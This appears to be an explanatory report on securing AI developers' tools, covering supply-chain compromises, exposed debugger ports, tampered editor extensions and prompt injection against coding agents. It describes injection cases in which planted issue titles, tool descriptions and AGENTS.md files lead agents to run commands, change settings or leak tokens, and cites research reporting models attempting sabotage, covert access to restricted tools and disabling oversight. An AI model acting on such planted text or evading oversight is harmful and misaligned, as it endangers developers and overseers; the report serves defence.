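# Securing the tools that AI developers use to inspect, evaluate and build models

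## What the tools are and what an attacker gains from them

Developer tools are the programs that engineers and researchers use to write, test, build and release other software. In an AI laboratory they include code editors, debuggers, package registries, the automated systems that assemble releases, the software that runs training jobs, and the programs that score models. These tools store passwords and keys, run code on the laboratory's machines, and produce the numbers that staff use to make training and release decisions. An attacker who controls one of them may be able to steal from the laboratory, change what it builds, or mislead it about what it has built.

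AI developers use many such tools. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) uses the term "software supply chain" for all the components that produce, transform, store or serve an AI system's files, from the first collection of data to the model's answers in production. The most important files contain the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The easiest way to see how the components fit together is to follow a single change through them.

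### One change, from laptop to release

Suppose a researcher wants a model to stop refusing harmless medical questions, so they edit the script that fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller dataset).

The researcher works on a laptop in a code editor with a few extensions, probably with a coding agent, which is a model that reads and edits the project's files and runs commands. The laptop fetches the libraries the script needs from a package registry, a public service such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, or from a package mirror, an internal server that supplies copies of public packages to machines without direct internet access. If the model should also look things up in a medical database, the researcher adds that feature with an agent development kit, a code library for programs in which a model uses tools and takes actions. When a lookup fails, the researcher opens an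 inspector, a debugging program that shows what the model and the database server are doing and can send them test commands. To compare the model with other companies' models, the researcher sends requests through a model gateway, a server that forwards them to many providers and usually stores the keys for all of them.

Once the script works, it goes to the code repository, where colleagues review the change. Accepting the change starts the release pipeline, the automated steps that turn source code into a published package or, in this case, a container image, which bundles the program with everything it needs to run. As Cesarano and Monperrus point out, a single pipeline may build images, publish packages, export models and deploy the settings for serving them. A pipeline that does all this holds credentials for several registries and for the production machines.

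On the training cluster, an orchestrator such as Kubeflow Pipelines starts the job and schedules checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights. The training code runs on a framework such as PyTorch. Such frameworks accept third-party extensions, and *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on malicious ones, notes that an extension can take part in optimizing and executing the model's computations. An experiment tracker such as MLflow records the settings, data and results. This record matters more than a build log does in ordinary software, because two runs of the same training procedure on the same machines produce different weights, so nobody can repeat the job and compare the files bit for bit. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore consider the tracker's record the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced.

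The finished checkpoint goes into a model registry, and an evaluation harness loads it from there. The harness gives the model a set of tasks, scores its answers and records the results. If the model writes code, the harness runs it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to confine it. A grader is the part of the harness that determines whether an answer passes. In this case, it would check that the model now answers the harmless medical questions and still refuses dangerous ones. A release gate compares the scores with set thresholds, and then people decide whether to release the model. The thresholds and the list of tests are in a configuration file, which somebody can edit like any other.

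The table lists each tool's usual permissions. These vary between laboratories, which can narrow many of them. A tool "trusts" an output if it acts on that output without an independent check.

| Tool | What it can read | What it can change | Whose output it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editor extension or coding agent | The developer's files, settings and stored credentials | Source code, and whatever else the developer's account can change | The extension's publisher; for an agent, also the model and the text it reads |
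| Inspector | Messages between model, agent and tool server, with any keys in them | The state of the server it tests; some inspectors also start programs | The developer's browser and the server under inspection |
| Agent development kit | Prompts, the agent's memory, credentials for its tools | The actions that the agent takes | The model's requests and the tools' replies |
| Model gateway | Prompts, answers and the keys for every provider | Which model answers, and the text in both directions | The providers, and the packages it runs on |
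| Package registry or mirror | Uploaded packages and download requests | The code that installing machines receive | The maintainers' accounts; for a mirror, the public registry |
| Code repository | Source code, its history, and secrets left in either | The code that every later step builds | Any account or token with permission to submit changes |
| Release pipeline | Source code, signing keys, credentials for registries and clusters | Packages, container images, exported models, deployment settings | The repository, and the packages and build steps it downloads |
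| Training orchestrator and framework | Training data, settings, weights | Weights and checkpoints | The container image, the datasets and any extensions |
| Experiment tracker | Settings, results and logs of each run | The record of how a checkpoint came about | The figures that training jobs send it |
| Model registry | Checkpoints and the files that accompany them | Which checkpoint later steps receive | The accounts and jobs that upload to it |
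| Evaluation harness and grader | Test questions, expected answers, the model's output | Scores and logs | The sandbox's report of what happened, and any model used as a grader |
| Sandbox | The code and files placed inside it | How far the code inside can reach | Its own settings and the machine beneath it |
| Release gate | Scores and audit reports | Which checkpoint goes forward | The harness and the threshold settings |

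Most entries in the last column are the output of another tool in the table. A laptop can therefore affect a release decision even though nobody can operate the release gate from it. An attacker who alters the fine-tuning script on the laptop needs no access to the training cluster, because the pipeline will carry the alteration there unless a reviewer catches it. Changes also spread through shared components. When Nvidia updates a base image that laboratories use to build their containers, the update reaches both the training jobs and the deployed services that inherit from it.

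### Dependencies, tokens and trust boundaries

A dependency is software that another piece of software needs to run. Dependencies have their own dependencies, which engineers call transitive. A developer chooses the direct dependencies and rarely looks at the rest. To measure how many there are, Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference set of 48 open-source projects like those companies use in production. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, roughly a hundred each, and these resolve to 11,508 transitive packages. In total, the code runs to about 392 million lines, more than any laboratory will read.

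Attackers exploit the fact that installing a package also installs its dependencies. On March 31, 2026, someone who had taken over a maintainer's account for Axios, a JavaScript library with over 100 million weekly downloads, added one new dependency, "plain-crypto-js", without changing the library's name or purpose. According to *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), when anyone installed the new Axios release, npm also installed plain-crypto-js and automatically ran its installation script, which fetched a backdoor suited to the victim's operating system.

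A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. The receiving server usually checks whether the token is valid but cannot tell who is presenting it, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Some tokens expire within minutes and permit one action, while others last for months and give broad access. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attacker behind the October 2026 compromise of the LiteLLM gateway had obtained a token that controlled all of the project's code repositories. Developers also leave tokens unprotected. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, repeats an earlier RAND figure of 5.5 unprotected secrets in every 1,000 changes saved to the code-hosting site GitHub. It adds that machine-learning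 work creates many more opportunities for exposure because it uses so many keys.

A trust boundary is a point where code or data arrives from a source the receiving side does not control, so anything that crosses it needs to be checked. Installing a package crosses a trust boundary. Passing a model's answer to the grader does too, though someone who wrote both the harness and the test may not notice. Language models make these boundaries harder to draw because they take in data and instructions through the same channel. An email or web page that an agent reads can contain text that the agent then follows as a command, which is called prompt injection. Such text may make a chatbot give a misleading answer, but it can make an agent with tools run code or send out private data (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*).

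### Three kinds of loss

**Stolen secrets** are the most familiar loss. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that in May 2026 malware from the TanStack library reached two employees' devices and copied credentials from internal code repositories. A laboratory can, with some effort, cancel a stolen credential and issue a new one. Those repositories also contained the certificates that identify OpenAI's applications as genuine, so the company had to re-sign its applications and ask every Mac user to update. Nobody can revoke a stolen research idea, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a few lines of code or a short conversation can be enough to give one away.

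**An altered model** behaves differently from the one its developers meant to build or approve. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) gives an example in which the attacker modifies the wrapper, the code around the model, to change the model's behavior when certain conditions hold together. The weights stay the same, so comparing them with the original would find nothing wrong. File comparison also can't detect tampering that took place during training. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can confirm that a checkpoint is the one the cluster produced, but it can't show whether someone had interfered with the cluster.

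**An altered measurement** changes what the laboratory believes about the model without changing the model itself. If someone edited the grader to count dangerous answers as refusals, the medical model would pass its safety test. An investigator looking for leaked data or a corrupted checkpoint would find neither.

An integrity attack changes a model, a program or a measurement, rather than stealing information. Theft often comes first, because a stolen token may give the attacker permission to make changes. OpenAI found no sign that the attackers had used its credentials in this way, and it found no changes to its published software.

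### The attackers and where they start

Criminals generally start with no access to the laboratory. They want money, and credentials are easy to use or sell. In early 2026, for instance, a group known as TeamPCP planted a credential stealer in packages and build steps connected with several developer tools. Larsen and colleagues link the thefts to later extortion.

States can start from the same position with far more resources. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues grade attackers by the resources of a single operation, using a scale from RAND's 2024 work on model weights. The lowest grade is one person with some security experience, several days and up to $1,000. A criminal syndicate might commit ten experienced professionals for several months and spend $1 million. A leading state's ordinary operation corresponds to about 100 specialists working for a year with $10 million. Its top-priority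 operations correspond to 1,000 people and up to $1 billion, with access that the state has built up over decades and the power to intercept communications. The categories of criminal and state attackers overlap in real cases. Google's analysts attribute the Axios attack to a financially motivated group with links to North Korea.

An attack on developer tools apparently requires very little of this capability. The experts RAND consulted judged that even the lowest grade of attacker could feasibly compromise the software supply chain or use exposed credentials. They thought tampering with hardware would be much harder for these attackers. The ratings are judgments rather than counts of attacks, and RAND asked the experts about the theft of research ideas, so the ratings are weaker evidence about who could falsify an evaluation.

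Insiders have less money and often less skill, but they begin with legitimate access to code, clusters or results. RAND puts them in the same grade as criminal syndicates because defending against either takes a similar investment. In the best-known case at an AI developer, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed in 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) reports that ByteDance called rumors of damage across 8,000 GPUs (the processors used for training) seriously exaggerated and denied any effect on its large models. ByteDance later sued the intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with code over two months out of discontent with how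 it allocated resources. Even by ByteDance's account, a junior employee could disrupt a training project without breaking in.

The last attacker is the model. A coding agent starts with whatever files, commands and credentials the developer has given it. A model being tested starts with only the task, the inside of the sandbox and a channel to the grader, although that confinement can fail, as it did in the incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that organizations should treat such a model as they treat human insiders. The paper is about government agencies, but its two criteria, authorized access and actions that cause harm, apply equally well to a laboratory. The usual definition of insider risk includes unwitting harm, so a security team can apply it without deciding whether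 a model has intentions. The paper lists behaviors that researchers have seen in experiments, including sabotage, covert attempts to reach restricted tools, and attempts to disable oversight. It cautions that a model that does these things in a contrived test will not necessarily do them in use.

### Why attackers choose developer tools

As the table shows, the tools need broad permissions to be useful. A debugger has to read a program's messages, and a release pipeline has to be able to publish. Developers also install tools quickly, often to solve an immediate problem, and many tools then update themselves or fetch the newest versions of their dependencies.

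The Axios attack reached OpenAI through this combination. An automated workflow that signed the company's Mac applications downloaded and ran the malicious release while it had access to the signing certificate. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) traces the failure to two settings. The workflow identified one of its components by a floating tag, a label that can later point to different code, instead of a fixed version. It also had no minimum release age, a rule that makes the installer ignore packages published too recently for anyone to have examined them. OpenAI concluded that the malware had probably not obtained the certificate, partly because of the order in which the steps ran, but replaced it anyway.

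The attitude that these tools are harmless because they are not products is harder to document, but the incidents are consistent with it. Larsen and colleagues observe that companies trust code-sharing communities without always realizing it. A laboratory that has recognized the problem still has to protect every machine on which someone writes code. After the Axios incident, OpenAI began rolling out a minimum release age for packages and checks on where new packages came from. When the TanStack malware arrived six weeks later, the two employees' devices had not yet received the new settings, which would have blocked the download, according to OpenAI.

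## Debuggers and dashboards that accept commands over a local port

Debuggers can give an attacker a way into a laptop even if no malicious package is installed, because many of them are small web servers. The developer clicks buttons on a page in the browser, and the page sends requests to a program on the same machine. That program listens on a port, a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. Other software on the machine can send it requests too, including the browser when it runs code from any website the developer has open. Developers still tend to treat such a service as private because they think of it as "local".

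### How a website reaches a program on the laptop

A script on a web page runs in the visitor's browser and can ask it to send a request to almost any address, including 127.0.0.1 or "localhost", which always mean "this computer". Under the same-origin policy, the script can normally read replies only from its own origin, meaning the protocol, host name and port that its page came from. But the browser often sends the request even when the script can't read the reply, and an attacker whose request starts a program doesn't need the reply. Engineers call this attack cross-site request forgery. A server can also waive the policy by declaring that pages from any origin may read its replies.

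DNS rebinding gets around the same-origin policy. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into numeric addresses, and a domain's owner controls its translation. An attacker serves a page from a domain they own, then changes its DNS record so that the name points to the visitor's machine. The browser compares names, not numeric addresses, so it treats the local service and the attacker's page as one origin. The page's script can then send requests to the service and read the replies.

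*Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector* (Lumelsky, 2025) reports that Chromium and Firefox had still not fixed a 19-year-old browser flaw that let web pages reach local services through the address 0.0.0.0.

### The MCP Inspector

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic pioneered, is a common format for connecting models to tools such as databases and file systems. A program that offers tools in this format is called an MCP server. Developers can inspect these servers with Anthropic's MCP Inspector, whose downloads the security company Tenable put at over 38,000 a week.

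The Inspector consisted of a browser page, where the developer filled in forms, and a proxy, a background program that passed the resulting requests to the MCP server. Many MCP servers are ordinary programs that run on the developer's machine and exchange text directly with whatever program started them, so the proxy had to start such a server to test it. The browser page therefore sent the proxy the name of a program and its arguments, and the proxy ran that program.

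Before version 0.14.1, the proxy accepted commands without checking who sent them. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, identifies the fault as missing authentication between the browser page and the proxy. The proxy also accepted commands unrelated to MCP. Tenable confirmed this by sending a harmless instruction to wait ten seconds, which the proxy carried out.

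By default, the proxy also listened on all of the machine's network connections and accepted requests from web pages of any origin. Another computer on the same network could therefore send it commands directly, and a website could do so through the developer's browser if the developer visited the site while the Inspector was running. The attacker's program would then run with the permissions of the developer's account, which often cover source code and stored credentials.

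Lumelsky's company, Oligo Security, reported the problem to Anthropic on April 18, 2025, and learned that another researcher had reported it on March 26. The public record appeared on June 13 with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Version 0.14.1 creates a random session token at each start, and the proxy refuses requests that lack it. By default, the proxy also listens only on the local address and accepts only local origins. Some projects install their own copy of the Inspector, so a developer who updates the main copy may still be running an old one inside a project.

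The severity score measures how easy an attack would be and how much damage it could do. There is little evidence that anyone has carried one out. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated exploitation as "none", but it did so about twenty minutes after the record appeared, according to timestamps in GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database. CrowdSec's *MCP Inspector* (2025), which draws on a network of participating servers, reports that nearly all the exploitation observed since September 2025 came from automated scans of the whole internet, and it lists a single attacking address. EIP's *CVE-2025-49596* reports that the security firm VulnCheck classed the flaw as exploited in October 2025. EIP also counts five public exploits, but only one attacks Anthropic's Inspector. Two attack MCPJam's inspector, a different product, and the other two are a training exercise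 and a scanner.

Someone has therefore tried to exploit the flaw on Inspectors exposed to the internet. Neither CrowdSec nor EIP names a victim or describes an attack through a developer's browser. The lack of reported browser attacks is weak evidence that none have happened, because such an attack passes between a browser and a port on the same laptop, where no outside sensor would record it.

### The same fault in a shared server

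LiteLLM, the model gateway, had a similar test function that let users preview an MCP server before saving it to the gateway's settings. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), two test endpoints accepted the server's full configuration, including the command that starts it, and the gateway ran that command on its own machine. This flaw was in the genuine software, not in the malicious releases that attackers have published under LiteLLM's name.

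From version 1.74.2 until the repair in 1.83.7, LiteLLM checked that a key was valid but not what its holder was allowed to do, so any user of the gateway could run commands on it. A laboratory might give a key to a contractor or a small script just to send prompts, and the holder could then take over the gateway's machine and get any provider keys on it. The repair limits the test functions to administrators, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*.

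The evidence of exploitation is better for this flaw. CISA added it to its catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on June 8, 2026, a month after publication, and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it. GCVE (2026) also includes data from the Shadowserver Foundation, whose honeypots (decoy servers that record attacks) logged attempts from July until at least November 7, when they received 167 connections. This data covers only attempts on decoys, and Help Net Security found no published details of the attacks behind CISA's listing.

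EPSS, a statistical model, estimates the chance that someone will try to exploit a given flaw within 30 days. Its estimate for LiteLLM was 91% in November 2026, while EIP's page on the Inspector lists about 2%. The difference probably has more to do with where the tools run than with the flaws themselves. A gateway like LiteLLM is on the network continuously, whereas a developer may run an inspector for only ten minutes.

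### Notebooks and experiment trackers

Researchers do exploratory work in notebooks, which are documents that mix text with runnable code. A notebook server runs code for whoever connects to it, so an attacker who gets past its authentication can run code without exploiting another flaw. Jupyter, a widely used notebook program, requires a token by default, and Lumelsky compares the Inspector's fix to that requirement.

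Marimo, a newer notebook program, didn't check the user's identity on the connection that opened a terminal, a window for typing commands to the machine, although it did on its other connections (GCVE, 2026). The security company Sysdig recorded the first attack 9 hours and 41 minutes after the flaw became public on April 8, 2026. Nobody had published a working exploit, so the attacker built one from the description in the advisory, then stole credentials in under three minutes.

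Experiment trackers send messages to other systems, for instance when a training run finishes, though they don't normally run commands for their users. In MLflow, an attacker could misuse this messaging feature without logging in. MLflow checked the destination address, then looked the name up again when it sent the message, so the name could point somewhere else by then, as in DNS rebinding. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-64849*, the second lookup could lead to an internal service, and MLflow would pass the service's reply back to the attacker. The reachable services included the cloud provider's metadata service, from which a rented machine can often obtain temporary credentials.

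Cyber Daily's *Patch now! Hackers targeting critical vulnerability in AI engineering platform MLflow* (2026) reports that the flaw became public on August 2 and received its official number on August 17, and that attackers were targeting it within hours. CISA listed it as exploited on August 19. CISA rates its technical impact as "partial", compared with "total" for the Inspector and LiteLLM, because the flaw doesn't by itself let an attacker run commands on the server. Stolen credentials might still let the attacker reach the tracker's stored results.

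### Ray and the dispute over what counts as a flaw

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads training and other computing work across many machines. Users can submit jobs through an interface in its dashboard, and a job can be any command. For years this interface had no authentication. Security researchers recorded this as a vulnerability, CVE-2023-48022. Ray's vendor disputed it, arguing that Ray is not meant to run outside a strictly controlled network.

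The vendor's position has some merit. The job interface exists to run code, so a user who runs code through it is using it as intended, and the vendor had documented that the surrounding network must keep strangers out. But many users did not restrict network access. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* found servers around the world that attackers had already taken over. It also found that most scanning tools left the entry out of their results because it was disputed, so many teams never learned of the problem. MITRE ATT&CK's *ShadowRay* dates this first campaign from September 2023 to March 2024.

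The later attacks were larger and more routine. In November 2025 Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of its first report, according to eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay 2.0 Exploits Ray Vulnerability to Hijack AI Clusters*. Oligo did not find that attackers had compromised all of them. The group behind the new campaign mined cryptocurrency on the clusters it captured. Toyama (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Under Siege*, counted 803 attempted attacks in the last quarter of 2025, only 45 of them in October. Some came from established botnets, networks of hijacked machines, whose operators had added Ray to the products they attack automatically. One attack printed the server's environment variables, settings in which programs often keep their keys. These attackers mostly wanted computing power and credentials, but the same access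 would have let them change any model the cluster was training.

A second flaw weakened the vendor's argument more, because it affected Ray on a developer's own machine. Ray's developers had foreseen that a web page might send jobs to the local dashboard, so they made it reject any request whose User-Agent header, a label identifying the program that sent it, began with "Mozilla", as the labels of common browsers do. A comment in the code described the check as "very weak". OSV's *GHSA-q279-jhrf-cc6v* (2025) explains that Firefox and Safari allow a script to change the label, so a malicious page or advertisement could combine this with DNS rebinding and run commands through Ray. The page could also use the browser to attack Ray servers elsewhere on a private company network, so a strictly controlled network does not protect Ray if it contains a browser that can open outside websites.

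The official record scores the Ray flaw's severity at 9.4, the same as the Inspector flaw, but Red Hat's *CVE-2025-62593* rates it one step below critical because the attack needs both a visit to a malicious site and a successful DNS rebinding. In November 2025, CISA knew only of a demonstration. The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch* reports that on August 17, 2026, CISA listed the flaw as exploited and gave federal agencies three days to patch Ray or stop running it. This listing is the best public sign that attackers have used a flaw of this kind, although they may have sent their requests directly to exposed servers rather than through a browser.

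Ray 2.52.0 fixed the browser check and added authentication, but left authentication off by default. The vendor described its assumption accurately, but it was a poor one to build into the defaults of a tool that people run on laptops.

### What each repair stops

**Authentication on by default** stops strangers who can reach the port but don't have the token. It would have prevented the direct attacks on the Inspector and on exposed Ray servers. It has to cover every function, as marimo's developers found, and it doesn't replace checking what each user may do, a check that was missing in LiteLLM. A token also gives little protection if outsiders can read it. The current Inspector puts its token in the web page it serves so that reloading works, and anyone who can load that page can get the token.

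**Origin checks** stop ordinary websites from sending commands through the browser. When a script sends a request to another site, the browser normally attaches an Origin header that names the script's source, and the server can refuse sources it doesn't recognize. After DNS rebinding, however, the browser treats the request as coming from the same site, and it sends no Origin header for a simple page load. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes a second check for this case, in which the Inspector examines the Host header, which contains the name the browser used to reach the server. After a rebinding attack, that name is still the attacker's domain, so the Inspector refuses the request before the script can load the page and read the token.

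Such checks help only if they are on. The Python SDK for MCP servers now enables protection against DNS rebinding by default for servers on localhost, according to Mondoo's *GHSA-9h52-p55h-vw2f*. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-11624* describes an MCP database tool that added a host check but still allows every host and origin by default. The tool prints a warning at startup, but developers may not read it.

Binding to the local address means that the tool accepts connections only from its own machine. This blocks other people on the local network and scanners that search the internet for open ports. A web page can still reach the tool, because the browser runs on the same machine. Running the tool in a container can also remove the protection by accident. A program in a container has to listen on all of the container's network interfaces to be reachable from outside it, so the developer has to restrict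 the port to the local address on the host machine. Otherwise, according to the Model Context Protocol instructions for Docker, both the Inspector and the page containing its token become available to the local network.

**A separate account for debugging** limits the damage if the other fixes fail. A program that the Inspector starts has the same permissions as the Inspector's account. If that account can't read the developer's keys or change the source code, the attacker's program can't either, unless it exploits another flaw. The Inspector's container image already runs under an account without administrator rights. A restricted account helps less on a shared gateway, because the gateway needs the providers' keys and any command it runs may be able to read them. LiteLLM's operators would have to run the test function in a separate process, under an account that can't read those keys, and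 preferably on a machine with restricted network access.

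## Coding agents, extensions and agent development kits

The MCP Inspector ran any command that reached its port until the flaw was fixed. Coding agents run commands by design, with the developer's permissions, so anyone who can influence which commands the model chooses may be able to act on the laptop as the developer.

### How text becomes a command

The agent's program assembles the text that the model will read: the developer's request, any instruction files in the project folder, parts of the code, and descriptions of the available tools. The model replies with an action, such as reading a file or running a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). If its settings allow the action, the program carries it out. It then adds the result, such as an error message or a web page, to the text for the model's next turn, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. If the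 developer's stored credentials give access to a code repository or a training cluster, the agent's commands will usually work there too.

The program may label the parts that came from the developer, but labels alone don't rule out prompt injection. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built realistic examples for *HarnessSecurity-Bench*. In one, maintenance notes in a repository described deleting a job queue as a necessary step in repairing a scheduler. In another, the description of a documentation search tool contained a request for the agent to make an unauthorized administrative call to publish the search index. They also cite a demonstration on a copy of the workflow that Cline, a coding agent, uses to sort incoming issues. Instructions in an issue's title were enough to make the agent run shell commands.

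Some attacks work without manipulating the model. A tampered extension runs its own code inside the editor, and an ordinary coding flaw in the agent's software can give an attacker control even if the model never processes the attacker's text.

### The altered Claude Code extension

In October 2026 an attacker tampered with the Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor. The extension adds Anthropic's coding agent to the editor.

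The attack began at Fireworks, a supplier that trains and runs models for others. Cursor had given it a key to a storage area. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that Fireworks discovered unauthorized use of its internal credentials on October 6, and that Uber and Notion traced their own incidents to the company. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the storage area contained traces (records of coding agents' sessions), a few of which still contained credentials. The attacker used those credentials to enter online services used by Cursor, and there found another credential that gave access to the marketplace.

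On October 29 the attacker placed altered copies of extension versions 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, for Windows and macOS, directly in the cache from which the marketplace served downloads. They were available for roughly 11 hours, from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, and Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received them. Many of those users may have received them without taking any action. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) explains that Cursor updates extensions automatically by default and that the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension.

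According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the code sent the attacker the computer name, username, developer's email address, public network address, and the names, but not the values, of environment variables. To give the attacker lasting access, it added the attacker's key to those accepted for login over SSH, a remote access protocol, and tried to turn on the SSH service and open a tunnel to the attacker's server. On most machines, the extension lacked the administrator rights needed to turn on SSH, so the attacker could not log in. Uninstalling the extension did not remove the added key or a script that retried the tunnel about once a minute. Cursor had the attacker's server taken offline, but still advised users to replace any credentials that an affected machine could reach.

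Early reports blamed Anthropic. The security company Phorion believed that the malicious version had come from Anthropic's official account on the marketplace, and one researcher titled a post "Anthropic hacked". Cursor later said that the attacker had changed cached files on Cursor's own servers, which did not require access to Anthropic's account. Anthropic's official channels did not use that cache. Neither did Open VSX, the public registry from which Cursor's marketplace takes its extensions, and it never contained the malware. A developer who checked that the publisher was genuine would still have received the altered copy.

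Attackers can also get an extension installed without breaking into anything. Several AI editors, including Cursor, are modified versions of Microsoft's VS Code and inherited its list of recommended extensions. According to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, the security company Koi found that many of these extensions did not exist on the Open VSX registry, so anyone could claim the missing names. A post on Cursor's user forum, *Flawed extension scanning*, describes what may be a similar case. According to this one user's analysis, made partly with a language model, Cursor was copying extensions over from VS Code when it installed one that had taken a legitimate extension's name and sent data to an outside site.

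### Hostile text and an unaltered agent

Developers often keep a file called AGENTS.md in a project folder to tell coding agents how to work there, and agents read it automatically. In October 2026 the security company Forever Security described one that had appeared in a customer's Downloads folder, disguised as engineering guidelines. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools*, the file contained instructions for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to an MCP server chosen by the attacker and install a malicious npm package. Forever Security's software blocked the package.

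Codex follows such a file only in a folder it trusts, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked there. A website can put a file in that folder without the user clicking anything. When the researchers reproduced the attack, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. The program was usually a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. In about half of the tests with a similar file written for Claude Code, Claude Code changed its settings and sent its traffic to the researchers' server, which exposed the user's login token.

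Forever argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents followed an instruction file and the browser saved a download, both as designed. That is true of each program alone, but an agent could still ask the user before it trusts a folder that websites can write to, or refuse to let a project file change settings outside the project.

The hostile text can also come from a service unrelated to code. OECD's *Zero-Click RCE Vulnerability in Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes 10,000+ Users* (2026) describes a flaw that could let a malicious Google Calendar event make Anthropic's desktop application run an attacker's code. The extensions had full system privileges and no sandbox. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, also reports that Anthropic declined to fix the flaw.

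### A coding flaw in an agent framework

OpenClaw is an open-source framework for running agents and adding tools to them. It is broader than an agent development kit, but both must control who can give an agent orders. Its gateway, which carries out commands, requires a token. A control page in the browser stores this token.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes the flaw recorded as CVE-2026-25253. The control page read the gateway's address from the link that opened the page, connected to that address without asking the user, and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore collect the token by persuading the user to click a link that named the attacker's server, then use the token to run commands through the victim's gateway. Restricting the gateway to the local address did not help, because the victim's browser made the outgoing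 connection.

OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw, which had a severity score of 8.8 out of 10, on January 30, 2026. The attack did not depend on the model, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have prevented it. The control page had to be fixed, as did the inspectors and dashboards that accepted commands from web pages.

### Checking skills before installation

A skill is an add-on that gives an agent a new ability, often by combining written instructions with code. OpenClaw's marketplace let people publish skills without formal review, a signature or a statement of permissions. In early 2026 attackers used it to distribute software that stole credentials from developers' machines. According to Bhardwaj, Koi found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed, about 12%, and 335 of them belonged to this campaign. A scan of 98,380 skills from several platforms confirmed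 only 157 as malicious, so the risk seems to vary greatly by marketplace and month.

Most scanners look for signs of known attacks. Cisco's checks a skill against a set of patterns, while Snyk's combines fixed rules with a language model's judgment, which hostile text may also mislead. Cisco warns in its documentation that "no findings does not mean no risk." MCPShield records a hash of each MCP server's configuration, which reveals later changes but not whether the configuration was malicious from the start.

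Bhardwaj's own tool, SkillFortify, tries to prove that a skill can't use more access than its author declares. The author declares a level of access to each resource: none, read, write or admin. The tool then examines the code and calculates the highest level that the skill might use, rounding up where the behavior is uncertain. Rounding up ensures that the estimate is at least as high as the access the skill really uses. If the estimate is no higher than the declared level, the skill can't exceed that level.

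The proof would catch a text formatter that secretly opens a network connection, but it can't show that the declared access is safe to grant. A backup skill needs to read files and send them over the network, and a skill that steals files needs the same permissions. The proof also holds only within the tool's model of the system, which assumes a perfect sandbox. A skill's written instructions may also lead the agent to misuse some other tool, which is hard to rule out by analyzing the skill's code.

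Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, a collection he assembled himself. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, of 96.15%, so it must have caught 250 malicious skills and missed 20. Bhardwaj also reports that the tool's analysis of how information flows through a skill found nothing that pattern matching had missed. The detection score is therefore evidence only for fairly conventional scanning, so the case for the formal method depends on the proof.

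### What happens when protections are switched on

A laboratory that can't screen out every hostile skill or file has to limit what an agent does after reading one. Zhu and colleagues tested such limits in six coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, gptme, Qwen Code and GitHub Copilot. They ran all six with the same model, GLM-5.2, so that differences in the results would come from the programs around the model.

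The benchmark has 23 programming tasks. Each pairs a legitimate request that the agent can complete safely with planted text or files that encourage a harmful action. The researchers ran each task ten times per agent and setting, in fresh containers, for a total of 2,500 trials. Automatic checks examined the files, databases and network records. Utility is the share of checks on the requested work that passed. Attack success is the share of checks that found the attacker's intended effect, such as a deleted table or a secret on the attacker's server. An agent that refused in words but ran the command anyway would still count as compromised.

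| Protection | Agents compared | Attack success, off → on | Utility, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of actions by a second model | 6 | 95.6% → 29.2% | 95.4% → 77.1% |
| Network isolation | 6 | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 6 | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 6 | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| List of forbidden commands | 4 | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
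| Limits on MCP tools | 6 | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Limits on file locations | 4 | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 5 | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80% |
| Prompt injection filter | 1 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

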